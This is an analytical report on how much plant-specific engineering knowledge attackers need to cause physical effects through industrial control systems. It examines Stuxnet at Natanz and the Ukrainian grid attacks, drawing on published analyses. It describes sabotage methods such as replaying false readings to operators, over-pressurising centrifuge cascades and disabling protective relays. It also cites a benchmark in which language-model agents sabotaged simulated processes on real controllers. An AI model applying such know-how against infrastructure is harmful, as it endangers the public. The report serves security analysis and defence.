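# Site-specific engineering knowledge required for attacks on physical infrastructure

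## What an attacker inside a plant's network still has to learn

Power grids, waterworks, refineries and factories run on control systems, which are the computers, controllers and networks that measure a physical process and adjust it. Engineers also call this equipment operational technology (OT), as distinct from office information technology (IT). A controller is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps or breakers. The usual kind is the programmable logic controller (PLC). A remote terminal unit (RTU) is a controller at a distant site, such as an electrical substation, that reports to a control room. Control systems once used special hardware and were isolated from other networks. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes how cheap standard networking is replacing that hardware, which makes plants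 easier to run remotely but less isolated from the outside world.

An intruder can therefore reach a control system by much the same means that work against a bank or a hospital. Specialists disagree about what the intruder can do after that. *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, 2017) begins by noting that people have described attacks on industrial control systems (ICS) as both easy and impossible. Both descriptions are partly true, because the equipment often has weak protection or none, but the process it controls differs from one plant to the next.

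### One control loop

A simple control loop might consist of a water tank with a level sensor, a controller, and a valve on the inlet pipe. An engineer gives the controller a set point, the level the tank should hold. The controller compares the sensor's reading with the set point, opens the valve further when customers draw water and the level falls, and eases it back as the tank refills. This is a closed loop, because each adjustment changes the next measurement. A loop can also run open, on fixed settings that ignore the result, or in manual mode, with a person making the adjustments. Larger plants connect loops so that the measurement in one determines the set point of the next, and the loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. A change to one valve may affect another part of the plant some time later.

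Operators in the control room watch the level on a screen and can change the set point or take over the valve themselves. If the tank is miles away, an RTU sends the readings in by radio or telephone line. The historian is a database that stores past measurements for engineers and managers to review. Engineers use the engineering workstation to write and load the controller's program, and it often holds the most complete copy of that program, including their comments.

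The safety system has its own sensors, logic and actuators (the valves, switches and motors that act on the process), and its only task is to bring the plant to a safe stop when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On the tank, a separate switch near the rim might shut the inlet regardless of the main controller's commands. Safety systems traditionally had no connection to the ordinary controls, so that a fault in one would not affect the other. Some newer designs exchange data with them, and NIST lists easier data sharing as an advantage.

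Some parts of any plant are not connected to a network. A tank, for example, may have an overflow pipe, or a hand valve that a maintenance crew half closed years ago and forgot. An attacker who can read every computer on the site learns what the sensors measure and what the engineers wrote down, but has to infer the rest.

### From network access to broken equipment

"Attack" here can mean gaining access to the network, gaining the ability to change a controller, causing disruption, or causing physical damage. Each generally requires more knowledge of the plant than the one before.

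Getting into the network requires the least knowledge of the plant. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), a paper for the security training organisation SANS, adapts the "kill chain", Lockheed Martin's model of the steps in an ordinary computer intrusion. It divides an attack on a control system into two halves, the first of which resembles espionage. The intruder finds a way in, secures it against discovery, and copies information. Skills that work against any company are enough for this, and the intruder may not yet know even what liquid a tank holds. The company need not be the plant's owner, since suppliers and integrators (the firms that assemble control systems) also hold project files and remote connections. An attacker can skip much of this work where an owner has connected a controller directly to the internet.

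To change a controller, the intruder needs to know its make and model, the protocol it uses and the software that programs it. This specialised knowledge applies to every plant that uses the same product. Most such protocols and devices lack basic built-in security, as Green and colleagues note, so the technical barrier is often low. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *Control System Defense: Know the Opponent* (2022) that an attacker with the right tools is ready to do "virtually anything that a normal system operator can". This slightly overstates the attacker's ability, because an operator also knows which of several hundred controls belongs to the tank and what usually happens when someone changes it.

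Disruption is an interruption of service that ends when operators restore control. An attacker who wants it must know which devices the service depends on, but may need to know little else, because stopping a controller or blanking the operators' screens may be enough. Assante and Lee judge a simple denial of service far easier than making a process behave as the attacker intends, though they expect even a simple attack to need some testing. An intruder may also disrupt service by accident, since merely scanning the network to list its devices may cause a fragile communication card to fail. Ignorance of a plant therefore reduces an attacker's control over the outcome more than it reduces the chance of causing a disruption.

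Physical damage means broken equipment that someone must repair or replace, and causing it requires much more knowledge. The attacker has to know what the equipment can withstand, how quickly the process moves towards that limit, how the safety system will respond on the way, and what the operators will see. Assante and Lee write that attackers who want a significant effect on equipment must become "intimately aware" of the process and of the engineering decisions behind the controls and the safety system. Green and colleagues coined the term "process comprehension" for understanding the physical process, and the parts that keep it safe, well enough to predict what a change to the controls will do. Defenders need this understanding too, but one person seldom has all of it. According to NIST, working out the physical effects of an event in a control system often requires experts in the controls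 to talk with experts in the process.

Time adds to the difficulty, because a tank takes a while to overfill and people are watching it. Erasing a log may hide an ordinary computer intrusion, but a plant that malfunctions will draw attention even if the logs are erased. Green and colleagues conclude that unless the effect is instantaneous, an attacker must also deceive the operators and the automatic monitoring before changing anything. Their small test installation had one screen beside the process and another in a remote centre, and an attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would have had to understand both.

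Ralph Langner, a German consultant on control-system security, makes a similar distinction in *To kill a centrifuge* (2013), his study of Stuxnet. Stuxnet, the best-known attack of this kind, was malware that targeted uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Langner separates the IT layer, through which malware spreads, from the control-system layer, where it manipulates the process, and the physical layer, where the damage occurs. Each layer has its own weaknesses, and a damaging attack has to connect all three. Langner has also complained that people too often treat a plant like an office with different priorities and consider only an attacker who freezes the controls and causes downtime.

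How much more an attacker must learn to cause damage rather than disruption depends on the plant. If a tank has no safety switch or overflow pipe, a valve that stays open may be enough to cause damage, which requires very little process comprehension. Not every attacker wants to cause damage. NSA and CISA point out that where safety systems prevent a catastrophe, an attacker can still cause more limited effects, which may be all they wanted.

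In the second half of Assante and Lee's scheme, which covers the more ambitious aims, attackers use what they have copied to develop a capability for one particular installation. They then test it on similar or identically configured equipment before using it on the target. Much of this happens away from the plant, where the defenders cannot see it, and months may pass between the copying and the attack. NSA and CISA describe the same practice, and say that governments can easily obtain most control equipment and that poorer groups can often buy it from willing vendors or second-hand. A summary of their advisory in the trade outlet Industrial Cyber puts collecting intelligence and building tools before entry into the target, whereas Assante and Lee put most of the learning after entry. The two orders are compatible if enough information about a plant is available outside it, and how often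 that is the case is disputed.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The knowledge that an attacker needs comes from different places and goes out of date at different speeds.

Product knowledge covers the protocol, programming software and known weaknesses shared by every unit of a given model. Most of it is in the manuals. NSA and CISA observe that knowledge once limited to control engineers and operators has become easily available as ordinary IT has moved into control systems. Product knowledge also stays useful for decades because plants keep their equipment that long.

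Site-specific knowledge covers facts that are true of one installation only: its layout, settings, wiring, modifications and operating habits. Signal names are an example. Every measurement and command inside a controller has an address, which engineers call a point, and each site may give its points readable names, or tags, by its own convention. A stranger cannot tell from the address alone whether it belongs to the inlet valve or to a lamp in the corridor. Green and colleagues compared two copies of the same kind of program from one controller. The copy from the engineer's computer had titles and descriptions that tied addresses to parts of the plant. A copy read directly from the controller could lack all of these, and was then extremely difficult to interpret without other sources. They count matching signals to physical equipment among the most time-consuming parts of learning a process,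 and they found no single device that gave the whole picture. They also expect the work to begin again at each facility, even between two waterworks of similar design. Their demonstration on one small installation is enough to show what an attacker has to find out, but it is weaker evidence of how long the search would take at a full-sized plant.

Owners themselves can struggle to put this knowledge together. In 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies from other countries published guidance on the problem, *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*. They note that organisations often have no full view of their own systems, which are large, complicated and old. Where changes were not formally managed, knowledge of them may survive only among the staff. Older sites in particular depart from their original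 designs, so the drawings no longer match the plant as built. But NCSC also tells owners that much of what they need for a complete record probably exists already in configuration files, documents and monitoring tools. It warns them to guard the finished record closely, because pieces that reveal little on their own can reveal a great deal together, and a leaked description of a plant stays useful for as long as the equipment is in use.

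Some site-specific knowledge is written down, and it may be stored in places that are easier to enter than the plant. Assante and Lee found that a significant amount of information about the process, engineering and operations sits in corporate networks connected to the internet. Unwritten knowledge exists only in the memory of the staff or in the plant's physical equipment. The argument that attackers' lack of site knowledge protects a plant therefore depends on how much of the knowledge they need is unwritten, which varies with their aim. Even good site knowledge can go out of date. Langner judged that a single configuration change at Natanz could have made the more elaborate version of Stuxnet ineffective.

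Knowledge of the plant's current state includes how full a tank is, which pump is out for repair, and whether someone has switched a valve to manual. NCSC classes this information as operational data, separate from design information, which describes how a system is built. Operational data goes out of date within minutes, so no manual or stolen drawing can supply it. An intruder with live access is well placed to get it, because the control system collects it. But to interpret a reading, the intruder must also know which instrument it comes from, its units, and what is normal on, say, a weekday morning, all of which are specific to the site.

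### The claim and its denial

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can study the manuals as well as any engineer, and once it has access to a plant's network it can read the current state. But facts about the particular site are scarce, and many are unwritten. An AI with only network access therefore could not produce a chosen physical effect without long reconnaissance, meaning time spent in or around the target learning about it before acting.

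The opposing view is that a capable AI system can learn the site on the spot from project files, tag names, stored measurements and the way the process responds. Langner argued, before today's language models existed, that the method behind Stuxnet was general enough to teach in a school and eventually to write into algorithms. *PLCBench* (2026) connected real commercial controllers to simulated processes and tested agents built on five families of language models. In 75 of 240 runs, the agent caused the intended physical effect and sustained it. However, the simulated processes were simplified and lacked details a real plant may have, such as a forgotten hand valve.

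## Stuxnet at Natanz: knowledge of one plant and a rehearsal on real centrifuges

No attack on a control system has left a fuller public record of what its authors knew than Stuxnet. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, discovered the malware in 2010, and the American security firm Symantec and Langner's consultancy then analyzed it. The code contains many facts about one plant in Iran because it checked each site it reached against them before interfering with any machinery. The code is much weaker evidence of how its authors learned those facts and of what the attack did inside the plant.

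### A plant that lived with breakage

The plant at Natanz enriches uranium, raising the share of uranium-235, the lighter form that reactors and weapons use. It feeds uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges, in each of which a tall, thin rotor spins about a thousand times a second in a near vacuum. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, engineers connect a group of them side by side as a stage, and connect stages end to end as a cascade. Each stage sends its enriched gas in one direction along the cascade and its depleted gas in the other. At the time of Stuxnet, a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and fresh gas entered at the tenth.

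Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, descends from a European design of around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Its rotor can fail from excess gas pressure or from vibration. Extra gas presses harder on the spinning wall, and at high enough pressure the gas turns solid, which can throw the rotor off balance. The rotor also vibrates strongly at certain speeds, and because the IR-1 runs above some of these, it has to pass through them at every start and stop. According to Langner, Iran never got the machine to run reliably. He thinks Iran lowered the gas pressure to protect the rotors, which reduced output, and accepted constant breakage because it could build centrifuges faster than they failed.

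A plant like that has to keep running while its centrifuges break. Iran gave every centrifuge a vibration sensor and three fast valves. When a rotor starts to shake, the valves cut the centrifuge off from its stage, and staff can replace it while the rest of the cascade keeps running. But cutting off several centrifuges in one stage raises the gas pressure in the others. Iran therefore added an exhaust valve to each stage, with its own small pressure controller, to release surplus gas into the dump system. Other enrichment plants use the dump system only to empty a cascade in an emergency.

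No supplier's manual described this arrangement, which Langner calls the Cascade Protection System. He doubts that it came from Khan, since Pakistan apparently never had so many centrifuge failures, and he guesses that the exhaust valves date from between 2003 and 2006. A photograph of a cascade built by Urenco, the European company whose design the IR-1 follows, shows no valves. Several governments knew the old European centrifuge well, but they could not have learned from that alone how Natanz worked.

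### The attack on pressure

Langner distinguishes two attacks in Stuxnet, one on gas pressure and one on rotor speed. The pressure attack came first and was about ten times as complex. Someone uploaded a copy of the malware carrying it to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec study, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues worked out what this early version did and found that its control servers had been registered in November 2005, before the plant was producing anything.

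The code took over the large Siemens controllers that ran the protection system. It let the plant's own program run until the attack, then recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played them back in a loop to both the program and the operators. Meanwhile it closed the isolation valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each of up to six cascades but left the feed stage open, so gas kept flowing into a much smaller space. The exhaust valves should then have opened, but separate pressure controllers operated them. Langner believes, with some doubt, that the code made those controllers read any pressure as normal. After about two hours, or sooner if the pressure had risen far enough, the code opened most of the other valves and went back to waiting.

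To write the attack code, Stuxnet's developers had to know that Iran had added exhaust valves and that separate controllers operated them. They also had to know how many centrifuges each of the 15 stages held. McDonald and colleagues found a table in the code that matches the known arrangement at Natanz, and Langner found that six extra pressure sensors have the same numbers in the code as in the plant. The developers also needed to predict how gas would behave in a cascade with two thirds of its machines shut off, which no operator would ever have seen. Langner concludes that they could not have learned all of this from network traffic and computer configurations at Natanz.

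Analysts who have studied the code still disagree about what the attack would have done. McDonald and colleagues think it was meant to raise the pressure enough to cause serious damage. Because the attack closely monitored pressure and vibration, Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear rotors out early without exposing themselves by causing a crash. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, considered two cases in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). If the valves at the ends of the cascade also closed, the attack could destroy up to a third of the centrifuges. If they stayed open, the cascade would settle down with little harm, unless the initial surge of gas broke some rotors first. The Institute could not tell from the code which case applied.

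### The attack on speed

By mid-2009 the attackers had switched to a different part of the plant. A frequency converter sets the speed of each centrifuge's electric motor, and smaller Siemens controllers send the converters their instructions. The new code took over these controllers and, about once a month, either drove the rotors far above their normal speed for fifteen minutes or slowed them towards a stop and brought them back over fifty minutes. Each run could push rotors through the speeds at which they vibrate.

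This attack was much cruder. It suspended the plant's own program while the attack ran, without recording or replaying anything, so any screen showing rotor speed would have kept displaying the last normal figure. It left the protection system alone, so when a rotor broke, the valves would still isolate that centrifuge. Langner points out that anyone in the centrifuge hall without ear protectors could have heard the machines slow down and speed up again.

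The attack on rotor speed also needed less understanding of the process. The attackers had to know how IR-1 rotors in general respond to changes of speed, and exactly which equipment drove the rotors at Natanz, which was harder to find out. The code looked for frequency converters from two manufacturers, Vacon of Finland and Fararo Paya of Tehran. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), an earlier report from the same Institute, drew on officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects the plant. It reported that Iran had never declared which converters it used, and had never let inspectors see the control equipment closely enough to identify the controllers. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew more about its equipment than the inspectors did.

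Albright and colleagues could not independently confirm that Natanz had those converters. The code matched the IR-1 in the speed to which it returned the motors, which is within one hertz of the design speed that officials had given the Institute. One of those officials also said that Iran often ran the centrifuges more slowly to reduce breakage. If so, the attackers either worked from the design figure or accepted a little extra strain on the machines. Operating habits of this kind do not appear in documents, but the difference did not matter because the code accepted a wide band of speeds as normal.

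### How the code recognised the plant

By September 2010 Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). Almost none of them were used for enriching uranium, so the code needed a reliable way to detect when it had reached its target.

The early version read the labels in the engineers' project file. McDonald and colleagues showed that the code accepted a label only if it named one of eight centrifuge modules, a cascade within that module, and a centrifuge or valve. The number of the centrifuge or valve also had to fit a cascade of 164 machines in 15 stages. Three of the eight module names appear in public descriptions of Natanz. The code then scored each cascade on how well its equipment matched, selected the six best, and built its own table of addresses. The code repeated these checks whenever an engineer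 loaded a new program onto the controller.

Stuxnet then waited until the cascades had been running for weeks, the valves were not moving, and most of the pressures were in the expected range. McDonald and colleagues estimate that this took about 30 days.

The later version checked for a particular controller and communications module, and for at least 33 converters from the two manufacturers. It then monitored the speeds that the converters reported, and attacked only after about 13 days of normal running. Albright and colleagues note that Iran had also bought converters from German and Turkish companies, sometimes by smuggling, and changed suppliers several times. A centrifuge module fitted with other makes of converter would have been safe from the speed attack, whether or not anyone at Natanz intended that protection.

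The early version of Stuxnet worked out at Natanz which address belonged to which valve, so its developers did not have to write in every address beforehand. This worked only if the labels followed a pattern they already knew. They were not sure of the pattern in detail, since the code allowed for three ways of numbering centrifuges within a cascade. Green and colleagues count matching signals to equipment among the slowest parts of learning a process, and here the code did part of it automatically, using a file on a computer at the site. People still had to supply the meaning of the labels. The developers also decided which valves to close, in what order and for how long, because they understood what would follow.

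Symantec's analysts had the complete later version of Stuxnet, but the summary of their dossier still described its target as a control system "likely in Iran, such as a gas pipeline or power plant". They could not tell what the motors were turning from knowing exactly which controllers and converters the code targeted.

### The evidence for a rehearsal

Assante and Lee expect attackers to test a damaging attack on similar equipment first. For Stuxnet, such a test would have required a secret enrichment plant, or at least part of one.

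Langner infers that the attackers tested the code on a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges running on real gas. He argues that the code was far too complex to have worked without thorough testing, and that tests on empty machines would have shown little, because an empty centrifuge responds quite differently to changes in pressure or speed than one full of uranium hexafluoride. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes his estimate that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack, and most of that into the pressure attack and the mock-up cascade it needed. The Institute's analysis lends some support to the inference, since it describes effects that planners would have wanted to test. Its specialists had only preliminary calculations for the first surge of gas, and they wrote that the effect on a centrifuge whose valves stay closed is not well understood, because this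 does not happen in normal operation.

Langner's argument assumes careful attackers, and they may have been less careful than he supposes. He admits that the pressure attack may have achieved nothing and that the attackers may have changed tactics in 2009 for that reason. In a passage marked as speculation, Symantec's dossier describes a much smaller effort, in which a core team of five to ten developers would have built the code in about six months and tested it on a copy of the controllers and the devices attached to them. The passage does not mention centrifuges.

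Before Langner published his study, the New York Times article *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) cited unnamed intelligence and military experts who said that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear complex on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. It quoted an American nuclear intelligence expert, also unnamed, as saying that "to check out the worm, you have to know the machines". It added that the United States had obtained centrifuges of the same family when Libya gave up its nuclear programme in late 2003, and had sent them to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The historian Avner Cohen, the only specialist named on this point, saw a strong Israeli signature in Stuxnet but said he had no specific knowledge.

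A year later, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) described a joint programme code-named Olympic Games, citing people who had taken part in it. In an interview that week for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said that the Americans had attacked their own mock-up and one day brought back the rubble of a centrifuge destroyed by computer commands. WGBH called the mock-up a full-scale replica of Natanz on the grounds of the American national laboratories. Natanz had thousands of centrifuges, so "full-scale" is hard to take literally, and Langner's argument requires only one cascade. Nakashima and Warrick of the Washington Post also attributed Stuxnet to American and Israeli experts that week, and they too relied on officials.

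Neither government has acknowledged Stuxnet or the tests. The firmest evidence concerns the code, which two teams analyzed separately. Langner (2011) noted that Symantec had verified many of his results, including the replay of recorded readings. A rehearsal on real centrifuges is probable but not proven. The evidence for it is two newspaper reports with unnamed sources and one engineering inference. These agree with each other, and the Libyan centrifuges show that the Americans had the means. But the two reports share an author, and the inference appeared after both, so they are not three independent sources.

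### Where the knowledge came from

Reports of spies inside the plant need the same caution. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in Yahoo News, citing unnamed intelligence sources, that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the Americans and Israelis. The engineer reportedly supplied information about Natanz and later helped bring the malware in. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, where Modderkolk works, named a Dutch engineer as the man who carried it in. The two accounts differ on who did what, and no government has confirmed either.

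The code offers indirect support. The early version could travel only inside Siemens project files, so Langner concludes that somebody had to bring it to an engineer's computer, perhaps on a USB stick. The 2009 version could spread by itself through local networks, which he takes as a sign that the attackers had lost their direct route. Symantec traced 12,000 of its infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. A contractor who unknowingly carried an infected laptop would explain this evidence as well as a spy would. Even if a spy carried the malware into the plant, that would not show that the spy also explained how its exhaust valves work.

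The attackers could also have learned about the plant in other ways. Symantec's analysts suggest that an insider stole the design documents, or that an earlier piece of malware collected them. Sanger told WGBH that the Americans and Israelis had designed the worm from data gathered beforehand. Langner thinks the worm's developers drew on the people who had already sabotaged Iran's programme by selling it doctored parts. Those sellers would have known what Iran had ordered. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with Turkish frequency converters bound for a smaller enrichment plant at Natanz.

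Iran also revealed some details of the plant itself. Langner began his research believing that the layout was secret, then found Iranian television footage in which the operators' screens showed the stages, valves and pressures of a cascade. When his group published a still with lines drawn between the stages, the Iranian engineers added the same lines to their own software. The material he dates runs from 2008 to 2012, and the early version of Stuxnet was already circulating in 2007, so the designers of the pressure attack cannot have learned the layout from it. Langner's group could also read the screens easily because they knew from the code what to look for. Even so, a patient outsider could now find in public much of what had seemed to be the plant's best-kept secret.

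### About a thousand centrifuges

Albright and colleagues found that Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009. Officials close to the IAEA had told them that ordinary breakage could reach ten per cent a year. At that rate the whole plant would have lost some 220 machines in three months. Most of the trouble was in one module, where Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades by the end of January 2010. Broad and colleagues reported that Stuxnet had destroyed roughly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, but Albright and colleagues' figures support a smaller share of all the machines installed.

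The timing fits Stuxnet. Symantec dates the first infection by the 2009 version to 23 June 2009. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic agency, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", but claimed that his staff had caught it before it did any harm. The same month, President Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

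But the inspectors counted centrifuges and did not examine them for causes. In the troubled module, the number of cascades enriching uranium had already fallen from twelve in June 2009 to ten in August. If Stuxnet caused that drop, it had little time to reach an isolated network and then monitor the rotors for two weeks before acting. Albright and colleagues found a bad batch of parts a poor explanation, mainly because the centrifuges had run for so long before they failed. They could not rule out that safety equipment outside Stuxnet's control had saved many rotors. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though the plant used more gas to produce it. Langner adds that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had another cause.

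The effect of the pressure attack is even harder to establish. Early in the plant's life up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed, far more than Iran had expected. The Institute noted that this is close to the 18 per cent its analysis would allow for one version of the attack, but that incompetent operators could also explain it. Nobody can tell from the plant's records whether the cause was sabotage or a design that constantly broke on its own, and this ambiguity suited the attackers. The case is therefore weak evidence that even the best-prepared attack produces a predictable result.

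Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by about two years. He adds that in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges and some 4,000 running, so even destroying every working machine would not have ended the programme.

### The cost, and whether anyone has to pay it again

Scholars of international security have used Stuxnet to argue that attacks of this kind will stay rare. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay argued that turning access into a physical effect was so complicated that it made attack harder, and defence more feasible, than most people assumed. He thought this complexity gave a modest extra advantage to states that were already strong, whereas many officials had feared that digital weapons would let weak states or small groups do cheap and anonymous damage to strong ones.

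In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton concluded that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran to defend against, and that precise physical effects are expensive to achieve by computer. She attributed the expense to skills and organisation, since an attacker needs people who know the plant as well as people who know the software. But she also estimated that both sides valued what was at stake at roughly a hundred times what they spent. High cost therefore protects a target only if no attacker values the result enough to pay it, and two governments apparently valued the result at Natanz that much.

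Langner agrees that Stuxnet took the resources of a state, above all for intelligence, infiltration and testing, but he denies that the next attacker would need as much. Much of the money went into making the sabotage look like bad luck, and an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can skip that. Natanz was also close to unique, whereas power stations and chemical plants buy standard control systems from a handful of vendors and often configure them in similar ways. An engineer who knows a system at one power station can use most of that knowledge at the next, as the job advertisements show. Once somebody has worked out a technique, programmers can build it into a point-and-click tool that takes far less skill to use than the technique took to invent.

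Langner's argument is strongest for product knowledge. The techniques he lists as Stuxnet's legacy, such as taking control away from a running program or feeding it false readings, apply to Siemens controllers in general and work the same way wherever they are used. The routine that read the engineers' labels could also be packaged for plants that label things in a known way. The rest of the knowledge that made Stuxnet expensive is harder to package, namely which valve Iran had added and why, and what happens to gas in a half-closed cascade. Langner concedes that a "genius mastermind" is still needed to find the weaknesses and design the attack. Where plants are truly alike, that person's work would carry over from one to the next. How alike they are is an empirical question, and standard equipment does not settle it. In 2017, the attackers who used Triton shut a plant down by mistake when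 they tampered with its widely sold safety controller.

Lindsay and Slayton generalise from Stuxnet, whose creators insisted on secrecy and whose target was the most demanding anyone has attacked in this way. Attacking a waterworks with no safety switch on its tank is much less demanding. Even at Natanz, the attackers' knowledge became outdated. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and by 2012 it had fitted valves that let operators vary the number of stages at will. The early version of Stuxnet, which looked for 15 stages and 164 centrifuges, would have found nothing to attack.

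## The Ukrainian grid attacks of 2015, 2016 and 2022

Blacking out a town is an easier problem than the one Stuxnet's developers faced, which was to work out how gas would behave in a centrifuge cascade that nobody had ever run half closed. A grid carries electricity at high voltage along transmission lines, then at lower voltages through distribution networks to customers. The lines meet at substations, where large switches called circuit breakers can cut any of them off. Control-room staff operate the breakers from a distance through remote terminal units (RTUs). Opening a breaker has much the same effect in any substation, so an attacker has to know which breakers to open and how to send the command, but needs hardly any physics.

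Protective relays make it harder to break the equipment in a substation. These controllers measure the current and voltage on a line and open a breaker when a fault threatens to wreck the equipment. They serve roughly the same purpose as a refinery's safety system, and they keep working when the control room loses its screens.

Four attacks on the Ukrainian grid between 2015 and 2022 have been publicly documented in enough detail to compare. Researchers attribute all of them to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. In 2020 the United States indicted six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included the one in 2016. Because the same group attacked the same country's grid each time, the cases give some idea of how much an attacker has to learn anew for each attack.

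### 2015: the operators' own screens

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional distribution companies within half an hour, and about 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. Assante and Lee wrote it with Tim Conway, also of SANS, and fitted the events to their own kill chain.

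The intruders had apparently been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. In the spring of 2015 they had sent infected Office documents to many Ukrainian organisations. At the power companies they stole passwords from office computers and used them to enter the control networks through the companies' remote connections, which seem to have required only a password. It is unclear whether they meant to cause a blackout from the start or decided on it after getting in.

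In the 2015 attack, the intruders took control of the operators' workstations, locked the operators out, and opened breakers from the control-room screens. E-ISAC and SANS point out that none of the malware found on the computers could have caused the outage, although some early reports blamed it. The malware had helped the intruders get in, and afterwards it erased computers to slow the recovery. The published count of substations taken offline was 27, which E-ISAC and SANS thought too low because one company's notice to its customers had listed 30 on its own.

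The intruders got much of the knowledge they needed from the control-room screens. Somebody had already matched the addresses to the equipment and labelled each breaker for the operators, so the intruders could skip that slow work. They still had to learn three different systems, because each company ran its substations with software from a different supplier. Anyone could identify the three suppliers by searching the web, and equipment vendors had also posted the types and versions of RTU in use.

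The rest of the attack took more preparation. At one company the intruders found they could reach the backup power supply over the network, and scheduled it to shut off so that the company's buildings would lose power too. They flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which E-ISAC and SANS first interpreted as an attempt to hide the extent of the outage from the operators, and later as a way to frustrate customers. They also replaced the built-in software of the converters that pass commands from the network to substation equipment. This left the converters beyond repair, so operators who recovered their screens still could not close the breakers from the control room.

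E-ISAC and SANS have high confidence that the attackers tested their tools beforehand. The attackers loaded the same replacement software onto devices at several sites within a short time. Luck could explain this, but they were careful about everything else. Nobody outside the group has seen any test equipment, and the analysts' own framework leads them to expect a test. The inference is still sound for the converters, which an attacker can buy commercially. It doesn't extend to a rehearsal on a copy of a grid, which the attackers hardly needed in order to open breakers from a labelled screen.

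All three companies switched to manual operation, closing the breakers without the remote controls, and restored supply within hours. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect as low relative to the whole country.

### 2016: software that sent the commands

Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation serving part of Kyiv lost power. This time malware sent the commands to the breakers, on a timer. The Slovak security company ESET named the malware Industroyer, and Dragos, an American industrial security firm, named it CRASHOVERRIDE. According to Slowik's (2018) conference slides, the grid operator switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. Published figures for the size of the outage are poor. The best one available for this report comes from OT Security Notes' *Industroyer* (2026), a set of teaching notes, which gives about 200 megawatts, or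 a fifth of Kyiv's consumption, for about an hour.

Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, reconstructed the intrusion from logs and recovered files in *Anatomy of an attack* (2018). The first infected emails may date from January 2016, weeks after the earlier blackout. The attackers were established in the office network by October at the latest and entered the control network on 1 December. They returned on 12 December and tried a single password on more than 100 machines, each specified by name. Slowik concludes that they had done a good deal of reconnaissance by then, although the logs that would prove it are missing. They worked from a few database servers that he thinks served as historians, which normally have connections to much of the rest of a control system. The blackout came 16 days after they entered the control network.

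Slowik writes that a junior security tester would recognise most of this. The unusual part was the software for operating breakers, which consisted of a common launcher and separate modules, each for one of four protocols that grid equipment uses. The modules contained product knowledge, and the attackers could reuse them wherever equipment used the same protocol. Most modules also needed a file listing their targets, which contained the site-specific knowledge. Automation saved the attackers work on the night but required more exact knowledge of the site in advance. An intruder at an operator's screen can read a breaker's label before clicking on it, whereas the attackers using Industroyer had to establish beforehand which addresses on that network belonged to breakers.

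The design also made the tool portable, within limits. Two of the four protocols are common in Europe and parts of Asia but not in North America, where an attacker would need another module. In *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), its first public report on the malware, Dragos considered the tool's use against other industries hypothetical because the attackers had shown no knowledge of any other physical process.

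### The step that failed

Industroyer cut off fewer customers than the 2015 intruders had, and for a shorter time. Dragos suggested in 2017 that much of the event was a proof of concept. Investigators also found another tool that year, built to make a common type of protective relay stop responding. Slowik reassessed the evidence in 2019 and judged the attack more serious. Dragos's summary of his paper describes opening the breakers as only the first step towards an attack on the relays, which could have ended in physical destruction.

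In Slowik's reconstruction, the attackers would open the breakers and then erase the operators' computers so that the operators could not see the state of the substation. Meanwhile, the relay tool would switch off the protection unnoticed. Staff under pressure to restore supply would close the breakers by hand, and current would surge into equipment with no working relay to interrupt it, burning the equipment out. Slowik told WIRED, in *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, that the attackers were "looking to do more than turn the lights off for a few hours".

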